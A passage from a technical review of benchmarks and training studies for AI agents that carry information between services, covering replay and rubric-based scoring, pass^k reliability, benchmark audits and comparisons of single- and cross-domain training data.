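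Someone building a benchmark could instead run more attempts and require only one success. An agent that completes a task 10% of the time has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. A person should then read the successful run to see whether the agent was just lucky. A person should also check tasks with no successes, since they could be either very hard or broken.

### Replaying the agent's calls

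Some tasks require the agent only to answer a question and leave every database unchanged, so there is no final state to compare. *VAKRA* (Naik, Murthi and colleagues, 2026) scores such tasks by rerunning the agent's tool calls. This IBM benchmark has more than 8,000 tools in 62 domains. An agent works in one domain at a time, but some tasks require it to combine database tools with document search.

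Scoring has three stages, and an agent must pass each one to reach the next. First, a program repeats the agent's calls and collects the results. It checks whether they contain all the information the reference calls return, regardless of which calls the agent used or in what order. If this check is inconclusive, for example because a date has a different format, a language model decides. Next, the same model judges whether the agent's answer is correct and whether the tool results support it.

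The last stage applies only to tasks with a policy about which sources the agent may use. One policy forbids the agent from using documents to answer questions about movies. A program checks the list of calls, and an agent that consulted a forbidden source fails even if its answer is right.

Replay can detect when an agent guessed correctly or already knew the answer, because its calls will not have returned the necessary facts. It also allows different sequences of calls to reach the same answer. The paper's method compares the combined results and does not match the steps one by one, although IBM's *Introducing VAKRA* describes the replay as verifying every intermediate step.

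The scoring rules on IBM Research's *VAKRA* leaderboard page differ slightly. If any expected tool results are missing, a model compares the agent's final answer with the correct one, then checks that the agent's tool results support it. An agent can therefore pass if it finds the answer from different evidence, or if it skips a necessary step but the remaining evidence looks convincing.

Replay requires tools that return the same results each time. Naik and colleagues host all the databases themselves, and a program confirms before each run that no tool's name or inputs have changed. If a task changes records, the builder also needs to restore the starting database before replaying it. Otherwise, in Ana's task, the insurer might reject the correct claim as a duplicate.

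The judge is also a possible source of error. Naik and colleagues use GPT-OSS-120B, which is one of the models they test, so it judges its own answers as well as the other models'. Their human annotators rated the quality of the questions, not the accuracy of the judge.

### Judging with a rubric

*VitaBench* also has tasks that a database comparison cannot score, such as recommending a restaurant. Each task has a manually written rubric, which is a list of small criteria such as "restaurant within 500m", and a language model judges whether the agent met each one.

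The conversations can be too long for the judge to assess reliably all at once, so a program divides each one into overlapping sections. The judge reads these in order, carrying forward the relevant information and a list of the criteria met so far. An agent passes only if it has met every criterion by the end.

Once the judge marks a criterion as met, the mark is permanent. The agent therefore gets credit for a restaurant it booked early in the conversation, even if later sections do not mention it. But if the agent cancels that booking and chooses a restaurant two kilometers away, the criterion about distance stays marked as met. A predicate that tests the final database would detect the change.

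The builders compared the judge with human labels on one model's runs. They also tried the judge without the sections, without the rubric, and without either:

| Judge's method | Share of tasks it passed | Agreement with people on tasks | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric and sections | 20% | 95% | 0.828 |
| Rubric, whole conversation | 19% | 90% | 0.604 |
| Sections, no rubric | 91% | 22% | 0.018 |
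| Neither | 82% | 32% | 0.067 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. It is useful here because most runs failed, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would agree with people about 80% of the time but have a kappa of 0.

The rubric matters far more than the sections. Without the rubric, the judge passed nearly everything, including most of the runs that people had marked as failures. Even with the full method, the judge's passes are less reliable than its 95% agreement suggests. If it passes 20 of 100 runs and makes five mistakes, up to a quarter of those passes could be wrong.

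VitaBench's judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the builders chose because it was not among the agents they tested. But they did test newer Claude models, so the judge could still be biased toward answers from its own model family.

### Repeating the same task

An agent that files Ana's claim correctly once may fail the next time, even with the same request and records. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced a measure called pass^k in *τ-bench*. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all $k$ independent attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds. For a task that the agent completes with probability $p$,

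$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts, but only a 66% chance of succeeding all four times. The first figure matters if someone can check the results and keep the best one. The second usually matters more for customer service, because each customer gets one attempt.

Pass^k also distinguishes between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose one agent completes the same half of the tasks on every attempt and fails the rest, while another has a 50% chance of completing each task on any attempt. Both average 50%, but pass^4 is 50% for the first agent and about 6% for the second.

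Real agents fall in between. The best model in VitaBench's original results averaged 30% on tasks that combine the benchmark's domains, and succeeded in all four attempts on 6% of them. If every task had been equally hard for the model, it would have succeeded in all four attempts on less than 1%, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

However, pass^k also magnifies errors that are not the agent's fault. If a judge or simulated user causes 5% of runs to fail at random, a perfect agent passes four runs in a row only 81% of the time. VitaBench examined 76 criteria that one model had failed to meet and attributed 9.2% of the failures to the simulated user.

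### Errors in published benchmarks

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, the 2025 audit that tested an idle agent on *τ-bench*, examines whether an agent can complete a benchmark's tasks if and only if it has the ability under test, and whether the score correctly shows that the agent completed them. The audit found that mistakes on these points can overstate or understate agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms. For example, SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, has too few tests to catch every faulty repair. Applying the audit's checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%.

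The idle agent scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than GPT-4o's 35% in the original experiments. Pass^k widens the gap because an agent that does nothing gets the same result every time. Its score stays at 38% however many attempts the measure requires, while GPT-4o's score falls.

Wrong labels cause agents that act correctly to fail. In its 2026 release of *𝜏³-Bench*, Sierra corrected tasks in the older domains, removing wrong expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. Scores from before and after such corrections are not directly comparable, since an agent's score may rise only because the tasks were corrected.

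Human reviewers can find these errors only if they can recognize them. For VAKRA, three annotators rated 120 generated questions on a four-point scale for faults such as contradictions and leaked answers. By Naik and colleagues' threshold, 87% of the questions that use only database tools were high quality, as were 96% of those from the setting that adds documents. But the annotators agreed 72% of the time on whether the database-only questions added unsupported facts, with a kappa slightly below zero. Kappa can be low when nearly every question gets the top score, so the ratings may still be right, but they are weak evidence that the annotators could tell faulty questions from sound ones.

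A builder can catch idle passes with less effort by running every task with an agent that does nothing. Any task this agent passes needs another requirement. When the agent should refuse a request, the verifier can require it to give the correct reason. For example, if Ana's visit had been on 10 February, the agent should have to tell her that the 30-day limit has passed and leave the insurer's database unchanged.

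### A verifier for Ana's claim

If the verifier requires the agent to state the amount Ana will receive, her request has to ask for it. Otherwise, a correct agent could fail for not mentioning it. Her message becomes "Can you claim my last clinic visit on my insurance, and tell me how much I'll get back?"

The verifier then has three predicates:

| Predicate | Condition |
|---|---|
| Claim | The insurer has exactly one new claim, for member M-88, for the visit on 3 March, at $240, and no other changes |
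| Clinic | The clinic's database is the same as at the start |
| Reply | The agent tells Ana that she will get $192 back |

The first predicate does not depend on the new claim's number. The last one can't just search for "192", because that would also accept "You'll get either $192 or $240." A language model could judge this one sentence, or the agent could enter the amount in a separate field for a program to check.

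The builder can test the predicates on runs whose correct verdict is already known. The table compares them with AgentSkiller's inclusion rule, used without its other checks:

| What the agent does | Inclusion rule alone | Three predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Files the claim and tells Ana $192 | Pass | Pass |
| Looks up the member before the patient, then does the same | Pass | Pass |
| Does nothing | Fail | Fail |
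| Claims $192 instead of $240 | Fail | Fail |
| Files the correct claim and changes Ana's address | Pass | Fail |
| Files the correct claim and books a check-up | Pass | Fail |
| Files the correct claim but tells Ana $240 | Pass | Fail |

The predicates still cannot show whether the agent followed the bridge rule, which allows claims only for completed visits. The agent has to open the visit record to find the date and price, and the same record gives the status, so its calls would be the same whether or not it considered the status.

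The builder can add the twin task with the canceled visit. Its verifier should pass the agent only if both databases are unchanged and the reply gives the cancellation as the reason.

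## How agents perform on cross-domain tasks

Agents usually complete fewer cross-domain tasks than single-domain ones. Cross-domain tasks also tend to take more steps and offer more tools, so the drop does not by itself show that agents are bad at carrying facts between services.

### VitaBench in 2025 and 2026

*VitaBench* tested 28 model configurations in 2025, including some models with reasoning both on and off. Each configuration attempted 100 tasks in each of the three domains and 100 cross-domain tasks, with four runs per task. OpenAI's o3 did best, averaging 48% in the single domains and 30% on the cross-domain tasks. Models with the same single-domain average can still differ on cross-domain tasks. GPT-5 also averaged 48% in the single domains but completed only 23% of the cross-domain tasks.

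| Tasks | Average of all models | o3 | Reasoning points per task | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-store services | 42.1% | 53.5% | 5.6 | 24 |
| Delivery | 38.0% | 53.5% | 7.4 | 20 |
| Travel | 20.7% | 37.8% | 9.7 | 38 |
| Joined | 16.2% | 30.0% | 10.3 | 66 |

Reasoning points are the things an agent has to work out to complete a task, whether or not the user mentions them.

The size of the drop depends heavily on which domain the joined tasks are compared with. They look much harder than in-store tasks, but the average model scored only 4.5 points lower on them than on travel tasks, and three of the 28 configurations did slightly better on the joined tasks.

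Reasoning before acting helped some models more on joined tasks than in single domains. With reasoning switched on, Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 22% to 29% on the joined tasks but stayed at about 44% in the single domains. Claude Sonnet 4, by contrast, gained five points in the single domains and less than two on the joined tasks.

The builders examined 76 failed criteria from Claude Opus 4.1's runs on joined tasks. Reasoning errors, such as mistakes about place and time or about how several constraints fit together, caused 62% of the failures. Errors in using tools caused 21%, and errors in dealing with the user, such as not asking about an ambiguous request, caused 8%. The simulated user caused the rest. Agents also gave up on tasks for which they had the right tools, and most repeated a failed call instead of trying something else.

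An agent could make any of these mistakes within one domain. The builders did not sort failures on the single-domain tasks the same way, so the percentages cannot show whether joining the domains caused the errors.

Yu and colleagues published results for newer models in November 2026. They used 25 tasks from each of the four groups.

| Model | Delivery | In-store | Travel | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
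| GLM-5.3 | 64% | 64% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64% | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 60% | 48% | 44% | 32% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44% | 48% | 36% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 32% | 40% | 8% | 12% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40% | 32% | 24% | 8% |

The table leaves out Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 48% on travel and 0% on everything else. That looks more like a fault in the set-up than a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 4.5 are not their developers' strongest models, so the best agents probably score higher than those in the table.

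With so few tasks, each score is imprecise. The standard error of GLM-5.3's 40% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{25}} \approx 0.098$$

or about 10 percentage points. GLM-5.3's true success rate on tasks of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 60%, so its score does not establish that it is better than o3 was in 2025.

Each of the six models scored lower on the joined tasks than its own single-domain average. Across all six, the average score was 44% in the single domains and 26% on the joined tasks. But every model attempted the same 25 joined tasks. If those tasks happened to be unusually hard, every model's joined-task score would be too low, and testing more models would not correct this.

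Published scores may also differ because researchers run the benchmark differently. The original tests used GPT-4.1 to play the user, while *MAD-OPD* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and reported an average over three scenarios instead of the joined score. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) is a separate benchmark that tests personalization over long-term interactions, so its scores are not a continuation of the original results either.

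### T1-Bench

Winata and colleagues tested 12 models in June 2026 on a wider range of combinations. Their benchmark has 525 tasks: 25 in each of 11 single domains, 20 in each of 12 combinations of two to four domains, five in a combination of eight, and five in all eleven together. Each model attempted every task three times. The table shows the share of tasks that a model completed at least once, calculated from the results for individual domains and the overall scores.

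| Model | One domain | Two domains | Three or four | Eight or eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 64% | 77% | 46% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 28% | 26% | 0% |
| Average of all 12 models | 52% | 51% | 35% | 0% |

Winata and colleagues report that agent performance drops steeply as the number of domains increases. The drop is clear from three domains onward, but adding a second domain made almost no difference on average. Eight of the 12 models did at least as well on two-domain tasks as on single-domain ones.

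Claude Opus 4.6 completed 40% of the tourist attraction tasks and 56% of the vehicle rental tasks, but 80% of the tasks that combined the two domains. These scores do not show that combining domains adds no difficulty, because the combined tasks do not contain the single-domain ones. If every combined task had consisted of one task from each domain, the agent could hardly have scored higher on them than on either domain alone.

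No model completed more than 4% of the single-domain food and dining tasks. Gemma 4 31B completed 75% of the tasks that combined food and dining with live shows, but every model scored 0% on those that combined it with hotels. The live-show tasks must involve much easier restaurant requests than the single-domain tasks do.

The scoring also makes long tasks harder to pass. An agent has to make every call in the reference, with the right arguments, and reproduce every output exactly. For example, an agent with a 95% success rate per output would reproduce all of them in 77% of tasks with five outputs but only 36% of tasks with 20, even if joining domains caused it no extra trouble.

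Such strict scoring may fail some good conversations. A language-model judge gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, although the agent failed about half the tasks on all three attempts. The judge's helpfulness scores could also be too high, since they correlated only moderately with people's (0.53).

Winata and colleagues attribute the failures to larger tool lists, longer conversations and dependencies between domains, but their results do not separate these causes. Conversation length is clearly part of the problem for the largest combinations of domains. GPT-5.4 nano averaged 50 turns, the maximum, on the eleven-domain tasks, so it must have run out nearly every time. The Claude models averaged between the mid-30s and low 40s in turns and still failed. The three GPT-5.4 models also ran with low reasoning effort, which may be why they did worse than the much smaller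 Gemma models.

### What the parts predict

One way to look for a cost of joining is to work out how often an agent should complete the whole task, given how often it completes the parts. Suppose an agent finds the date and price of Ana's visit 80% of the time. When somebody gives it those details, it files the claim correctly 70% of the time. If success on one part is independent of success on the other, the agent should complete the joined task

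$$p_A \times p_B = 0.8 \times 0.7 = 56\%$$

of the time. If it actually completes 40%, there are 16 points left to explain.

The two parts may not be independent, however. Perhaps the agent has trouble with both whenever Ana has many records. Even if each part keeps its own success rate, the joint rate $p_{AB}$ can then be anywhere in the range

$$\max(0,\; p_A + p_B - 1) \;\le\; p_{AB} \;\le\; \min(p_A,\, p_B)$$

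which here means from 50% to 70%. A score of 52% would therefore be weak evidence that joining the parts makes them harder, because it could come from failures that rarely coincide. A score of 40% is outside the range, so at least one part must have become harder once the agent had to do both.

Averages can also hide differences between tasks. Suppose half the patients have simple records, and the agent always completes both parts of their tasks. For the other half, it completes the first part 60% of the time and the second 40%. The averages are still 80% and 70%, which multiply to 56%. But the predicted rates are 100% for the simple cases and 24% for the others, or 62% overall. A builder should therefore calculate the prediction for each task and then average the results.

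On *VitaBench*, o3 and GLM-5.3 completed about as many joined tasks as the calculation predicts. Multiplying o3's scores for delivery and in-store services gives 29%, and it completed 30% of the joined tasks. For GLM-5.3, the same two domains give 41%, and it scored 40%. These close matches could hide a drop in scores caused by joining domains, because the joined tasks should be easier than the multiplication assumes. They are not pairs of complete single-domain tasks. The average joined task has 10.3 reasoning points, while an average delivery task and an average in-store task have 13 between them.

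A rough correction for length is to ask how often an agent would have to get each reasoning point right to reach its score. If a task has $n$ equally difficult, independent points and the agent completes it with probability $p$, its success rate per point is

$$q = p^{1/n}$$

For the average model, this gives surprisingly similar per-point success rates: 86% for in-store services, 88% for delivery, 85% for travel and 84% for the joined tasks. At 86% per point, a task with 10.3 points would succeed about 21% of the time, but the models achieved 16%. Length would then account for about 12 of the 17 percentage points by which the joined score falls below the single-domain average, leaving five unexplained by length.

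This is an estimate, because some reasoning points are surely harder than others. The remaining five points might not come from moving facts between domains either, since agents on the joined tasks also had 66 tools to choose from.

### When the first step gets harder

Early tests of web agents suggest that an agent's success on the first part of a task depends on how many parts follow, which would mean the parts are not independent. *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023) examined tasks that agents must perform in sequence. *MMInA* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) then measured success at each step.

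Their benchmark has 1,050 tasks across 14 websites. An agent might choose a destination from a travel guide on one site, then search for flights on another. It gets credit for its part on each site only if it has completed the earlier parts. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, completed 43% of the tasks on a single site, 3% of those on two to four sites, and none of those on five or more. People completed 99%, 95% and 88% of the tasks in these three groups.

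More revealing is how often the agents completed the part on the *first* site:

| Sites in the whole task | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57% | 23% | 13% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 69% | 33% | 40% | 42% | 31% |

Both models did much worse on the first part of a task when the task had more than two sites. Zhang and colleagues had matched the first parts by meaning, so these should have been about equally hard. Forgetting or miscopying a fact cannot explain the drop, because at the first site the agent has not yet found anything to carry to another.

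Zhang and colleagues point instead to the list of websites in the prompt. On a single-site task, an agent that got stuck could not switch sites, and it often succeeded by trial and error. With several sites available, it might leave the flight-booking site for the travel guide, find that it could not book a flight there, and return without remembering what it had already tried. Agents also sometimes stayed on a site after completing their work there because they missed the condition for finishing the step.

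They add that agents generally did well on the same parts when these were given as separate tasks. That may overstate the agents' performance, since even GPT-4V completed fewer than half of the benchmark's single-site tasks. But the trial-and-error explanation fits another of their results. When they gave Gemini Pro Vision records of its actions on earlier tasks, its success rate rose from 1.5% to 10.6% on tasks with two to four sites, and from 29% to 39% on single-site tasks.

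The models in these experiments are now old, and some later ones do almost as well when a task adds a second domain. Winata and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 made 96% of the reference tool calls on single-domain tasks and 95% on two-domain tasks. GPT-5.4, with low reasoning effort, fell from 95% to 88%. These figures cover all the calls in a task, not just the first step, so they are only indirectly comparable with MMInA's.

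The first-site results also show a problem with predicting the joined score by multiplying the parts' success rates. If an agent completes the first part less often because the prompt mentions more services, the joined score will fall below the prediction. A builder might then conclude that the agent is bad at carrying facts between services, when it failed before reaching that step.

### Controls that separate the causes

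To measure how much a cross-domain hop lowers an agent's performance, a builder has to test the same parts separately and together, keeping the list of tools and the number of calls the same. Ana's claim can serve as an example if the builder drops the bridge rule, which makes every claim depend on the clinic.

The builder first tests each part of the task separately. One request asks for the date and price of Ana's last visit, and the other gives those details and asks the agent to file the claim. In each test, the agent has only the tools it needs. The builder then repeats both tests with the clinic's and the insurer's tools available to measure how much the longer tool list lowers performance.

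Next, the builder puts two unrelated parts in one request. If Ana also had a visit in January, she could write, "What did my January visit cost? And please claim my visit on 3 March, which was $240." The agent must make the same five calls as in the original task, but it can file the claim without any information from the clinic. The last test is the original request, in which the agent must find the date and price itself.

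With invented results, the 16 missing points might break down like this:

| Version | Success rate | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Parts alone, only the necessary tools | 80% × 70% = 56% | |
| Parts alone, both services' tools | 76% × 66% = 50% | 6 |
| Both parts in one request, claim details supplied | 45% | 5 |
| Both parts in one request, claim details only at the clinic | 40% | 5 |

In this example, less than a third of the shortfall comes from having to use the clinic's information at the insurer. An agent that chose tools better might recover six points without getting any better at cross-domain hops.

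The last five points still combine the effects of the dependency and the boundary between services. An agent might be just as likely to miscopy a price within one service. To check, the builder could present the same records and tools as a single medical-billing service, with one policy and no prefixes on the tool names. If the agent still completes 40% of the tasks, the boundary doesn't lower its score, and the five-point drop comes from having to use an earlier result in a later call.

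Detecting differences this small requires many attempts. For the difference between 45% and 40% to be twice its standard error, the builder would need about 780 independent attempts at each version. Repeating 25 tasks 31 times would not be a good substitute, because the result might hold only for those 25 tasks. Using the same tasks in every version helps, since the builder can compare each task with its counterpart.

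Yu and colleagues measured performance within runs by marking every place where a task required an agent to use an object, identifier, amount or status from one service in a later call to another. Before they trained it further, the small model Qwen3-8B did this correctly in 6.7% of cases and completed 23.3% of the operations that had to follow earlier steps.

The 6.7% does not directly measure how well the agent carries facts, because it also counts cases in which the agent never found the fact or never attempted the later call. For Ana's claim, the builder could count only runs in which the agent read the visit record and then tried to file a claim. A wrong amount in one of those runs would be an error in using the price, not a failure to look it up.

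## What training on composed tasks adds to single-domain training

If an agent trained on cross-domain tasks becomes better at something than one trained on single-domain tasks, the two kinds of task probably require different abilities. Training results can therefore help an evaluator decide whether composed tasks are worth building. But the training sets must be alike in other ways, such as the number of examples, their length and the number of tools. A lack of improvement is hard to interpret, because the model may already have had the ability.

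AgentSkiller, Davinci-Tool and CrossEnv all report training models on their own tasks. A more controlled experiment on simpler tasks makes their comparisons easier to judge.

### Practicing one step or several

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a small language model on exercises with lists, search trees and other data structures. An atomic exercise has one operation, such as inserting 4 into the list [1, 2, 3]. A compound exercise has several operations in a row, and the model must track how each one changes the data. The researchers trained one copy of the model on atomic exercises and another on compound ones, for the same number of steps, and tested both copies on both kinds.

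Atomic training often improved atomic scores but did little to improve compound ones. Compound training substantially improved compound scores, while atomic scores stayed about the same or rose. Extra practice cannot explain the results on the hardest exercises, which require merging several earlier results, even though the copy with compound training practiced more operations, at 5 to 10 per exercise. On the hardest exercises, both copies performed single operations almost perfectly, but the compound scores of the copy with atomic training soon fell to nearly zero as the exercises grew longer.

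He and colleagues explain this with a bound on how often a model fails a compound task:

$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \le C \times \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the model's error rate on single steps like those in its training. For each situation that can arise in the compound task, we divide the average number of times it arises in a correct run by its share of the training examples, and $C$ is the largest result. $C$ is at least the number of steps, so with a 2% error rate the bound can at best guarantee that the model fails at most 10% of five-step tasks. If every insurance claim includes a point where the agent has the clinic's record and must fill in the insurer's form, but only 1% of the training examples include it, then $C$ is at least 100. With the same 2% error rate, the bound is then at least 200%, so it doesn't limit the failure rate at all.

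If an agent can't recover from a mistake in the first step of a task, it must get that step right at least as often as it completes the whole task. For example, if it files 90% of claims correctly, it gets the first step right at least 90% of the time. A good score on composed tasks is therefore evidence that the agent has some of the simpler skills, though having those skills is weaker evidence that it can complete the composed task.

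The researchers found the same pattern in a small test with tool calls. However, the compound requests in that test needed several parallel calls, none of which used another's result, so they are more like Ana's request for a check-up and a change of address than like her claim.

Even if single-skill training is not enough on its own, it can still be the better place to start. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) compared models that first learned from examples of separate skills with models that first learned from examples of composite tasks. Both groups then did reinforcement learning on composite tasks. The models that started with separate skills did better at every amount of initial data, even when the number of examples and reasoning steps was matched.

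### Adding cross-domain examples

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example trajectories. One version of each model learned from 5,941 single-domain examples. The other learned from the same examples plus 5,581 cross-domain ones. The table shows the scores of the two versions, in percent:

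| Model size | *τ-bench* | *τ²-Bench* | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.0 → 60.0 | 57.5 → 66.0 | 64 → 54 |
| 8 billion | 47.2 → 52.1 | 53.6 → 60.2 | 76 → 68 |
| 14 billion | 45.4 → 67.2 | 71.2 → 79.1 | 78 → 78 |

Before any of this training, the largest model scored 41.2, 36.1 and 44.2 on the three benchmarks. Single-domain examples therefore produced most of its improvement on *τ²-Bench* and all of it on ACEBench-Agent, another test of tool use. Most of its improvement on *τ-bench* came after Sun and colleagues added the cross-domain examples.

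But adding those examples also nearly doubled the training set, to 11,522. Sun and colleagues did not train a model on 11,522 single-domain examples, so the extra gains could come from having more data of any kind. (Elsewhere they count 11,763 cross-domain examples, which would make the full set about three times the size of the single-domain one.)

The drops on ACEBench-Agent are evidence that more data does not always help, though they may amount to only a few tasks. The trained models' scores are all even numbers, which suggests that the benchmark has about 50 tasks. If so, the smallest model solved five fewer tasks and the middle one solved four fewer.

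Each task in *τ²-Bench* stays within one domain, although Sun and colleagues describe the benchmark as a test of cross-domain ability. The gains on it suggest that cross-domain examples can help with single-domain tasks, as compound exercises helped with atomic ones. They are little evidence of whether an agent has become better at cross-domain tasks, such as using a clinic's records to fill in an insurer's form.

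Cross-domain examples might help mainly because they are longer. After training on the full set, the largest model completed over 60% of retail tasks that took six to eight tool calls but under 20% of those that took more than 14. Sun and colleagues report this breakdown only for the full set, not for single-domain training alone, so it is unclear whether the cross-domain examples helped most on long tasks.

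### Training sets of similar size

Yuan and colleagues come closer to comparing equal amounts of training data. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on 8,026 single-domain examples and, separately, on 8,545 cross-domain ones.

| Training data | *τ²-Bench* | BFCL v4 multi-turn | MCP-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 30.4% | 16.9% |
| Single-domain | 82.0% | 54.5% | 29.2% |
| Cross-domain | 83.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% |
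| Both | 82.9% | 55.6% | 50.6% |

Training on cross-domain examples produced much better results than training on single-domain examples on MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on real Model Context Protocol servers. Single-domain training worked better for BFCL v4 multi-turn, which tests function calls over several turns of conversation. The two sets worked about equally well for *τ²-Bench*, where Yuan and colleagues used only the retail and telecom tasks.

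The difference on MCP-Atlas is probably too large to be luck in the choice of tasks. Of the 89 tasks Yuan and colleagues used, the two models completed 26 and 42, a gap of about two and a half standard errors. But with only one reported model for each kind of training data, the gap doesn't prove that one kind is better.

Cross-domain training examples are also longer, averaging 20,445 tokens (including tool descriptions) compared with 10,373 for single-domain ones. A few very long examples account for much of this difference. The median cross-domain example has 10,709 tokens, and the training program cut examples off at 32,768. Even so, the model trained on them may have had more practice with long tool lists and outputs, which could help on MCP-Atlas whether or not a task carries facts between services.

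The single-domain examples probably contain more exchanges with the user, which might explain the result on BFCL. One part of BFCL tests what an agent does when a request lacks a necessary detail. Single-domain examples average 10.4 agent messages but only 5.9 tool calls, so on average at least 4.5 messages contain no call. Cross-domain examples average 7.6 agent messages and 7.0 calls.

A closer resemblance between the cross-domain examples and the benchmark is a less likely explanation for the MCP-Atlas result. Yuan and colleagues measured how similar the action sequences in each training set were to those in successful runs on the benchmark. The examples from systems that other people had built were the most similar, yet a model trained only on those examples scored 28.1% on MCP-Atlas, slightly less than the model with single-domain training.

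Yuan and colleagues detected facts being carried between services in only about 6% of the cross-domain trajectories they measured, so most of the benefit may have come from something other than the model learning to do this.

A similar experiment with software gives a clearer idea of how much luck is involved. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), some training tasks use one folder of code. Others require the agent to study how one project implements a feature, then add that feature to another project. The researchers trained a 27-billion-parameter model on each kind and ran it six times on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work:

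| Training data | Examples | Average score | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 46.2% | 3.9 |
| One project | 25,400 | 56.4% | 2.6 |
| Two projects | 3,500 | 55.4% | 2.7 |
| Both kinds | 28,900 | 58.4% | 2.1 |

Training on two-project examples gave almost the same score as training on one-project examples, with about a seventh as many examples and, because each is longer, about a fifth as much text. This may not make them more efficient, because 3,500 one-project examples might also have scored about 55%, with the other 21,900 adding little. Two-project tasks were also harder. The model that produced the examples completed 49% of them on its first attempt, compared with 72% of the one-project tasks, so the benefit might come from difficulty instead of from having two projects. Combining the two sets gained two points, which is less than the spread between runs, so it is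 weak evidence that the two kinds teach different things.

### Training from the same checkpoint

Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on single-environment examples. They then trained the resulting model with reinforcement learning on either single-environment or cross-environment tasks. Both kinds of training started from the same model, so the starting model can't explain any difference in their results.

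The comparison used three benchmarks, including DeepPlanning, which tests shopping under constraints, and Claw-Eval, which tests general assistant work. The table also shows three abilities measured from the agents' runs: output reuse (using one service's values correctly in another), later-step success (completing operations that must follow earlier ones) and joint success (meeting every goal and constraint in a task).

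| Training | *τ²-Bench* | DeepPlanning | Claw-Eval | Output reuse | Later-step success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.5% | 1.7% | 14.4% | 6.7% | 23.3% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 8.5% | 3.3% | 16.9% | 8.3% | 18.3% | 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then single-environment | 8.8% | 6.7% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 28.3% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then cross-environment | 11.5% | 7.5% | 20.0% | 11.7% | 33.3% | 8.3% |

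Cross-environment training did better than single-environment training on every measure. But on τ²-Bench, it only recovered what the base model had lost in the initial fine-tuning, and on DeepPlanning, it was less than one percentage point ahead of single-environment training.

The results on output reuse are the most relevant to cross-domain hops. Single-environment training made agents better at reaching and completing later steps but worse at using values from other services, while cross-environment training improved both. The single-environment result is consistent with agents learning to keep working without learning to carry information between services.

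However, the counts behind this pattern are probably very small. All the scores for the three abilities are multiples of one sixtieth, which suggests about 60 items per measure. If so, the agents reused a value correctly 7 times after cross-environment training, once after single-environment training, and 4 times before any training. A gap as large as 7 to 1 would arise by chance about 6% of the time, assuming the items are independent. The three measures also overlap, because an agent that copies the wrong price into a claim may fail all of them.

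Yu and colleagues do not say whether the two groups trained on the same number of tasks or on tasks of similar length. In their main training data, tasks with three or more environments average 9 to 14 steps, compared with about 5 for single-environment tasks. The comparison also leaves out *VitaBench*, where the fully trained 8-billion-parameter model completed 2 of 25 joined tasks and the base model completed none.

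Yu and colleagues ran a larger test to check whether the model had merely learned particular combinations of environments. They wrote 150 tasks for pairs of environments that had appeared together in training and 150 for pairs that had not. The trained 8-billion-parameter model outperformed the base model by 28 percentage points on the first group and by 16 points, or 24 tasks, on the second. Some of what it learned therefore applies to combinations it was not trained on.

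But the model had already seen every environment in the new pairs during training, and the same pipeline produced the training and test tasks. The model may have improved partly because it knew the individual services and the style of the tasks. To measure how much of the improvement came from combining services, the researchers would also need to test the model trained in single environments on the same pairs.

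### Why scores from different papers are not comparable

Comparing the trained models' scores to decide which pipeline works best would be misleading, because the three teams reported different scores for the same model before any of them had trained it. On the retail tasks of *τ²-Bench*, Qwen3-8B scored 41.2% in the tests by Sun and colleagues, 47.4% in those by Yuan and colleagues and 14.9% in those by Yu and colleagues.

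After training on AgentSkiller's full set, the same model scored 59.7%, 18.5 points above the base score in the same paper. The gain would be 12.3 or 44.8 points over the other two base scores.

Differences in setup could produce such gaps. For example, Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to play the customer. Yuan and colleagues limited Qwen3-8B to 40,960 tokens per conversation, while Yu and colleagues allowed about 64,000 but removed the agent's earlier reasoning from the conversation. No experiment in the three papers shows how much each choice affects the results.

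Yu and colleagues' set-up seems to lower scores for strong models too. GLM-5.3 completed 16.7% of the retail tasks in their tests, while the older GLM-4.7 completed 79.8% in Yuan and colleagues' tests. If agents often fail for reasons unrelated to the tasks, small score differences on this benchmark may reflect how well each agent handles the set-up.

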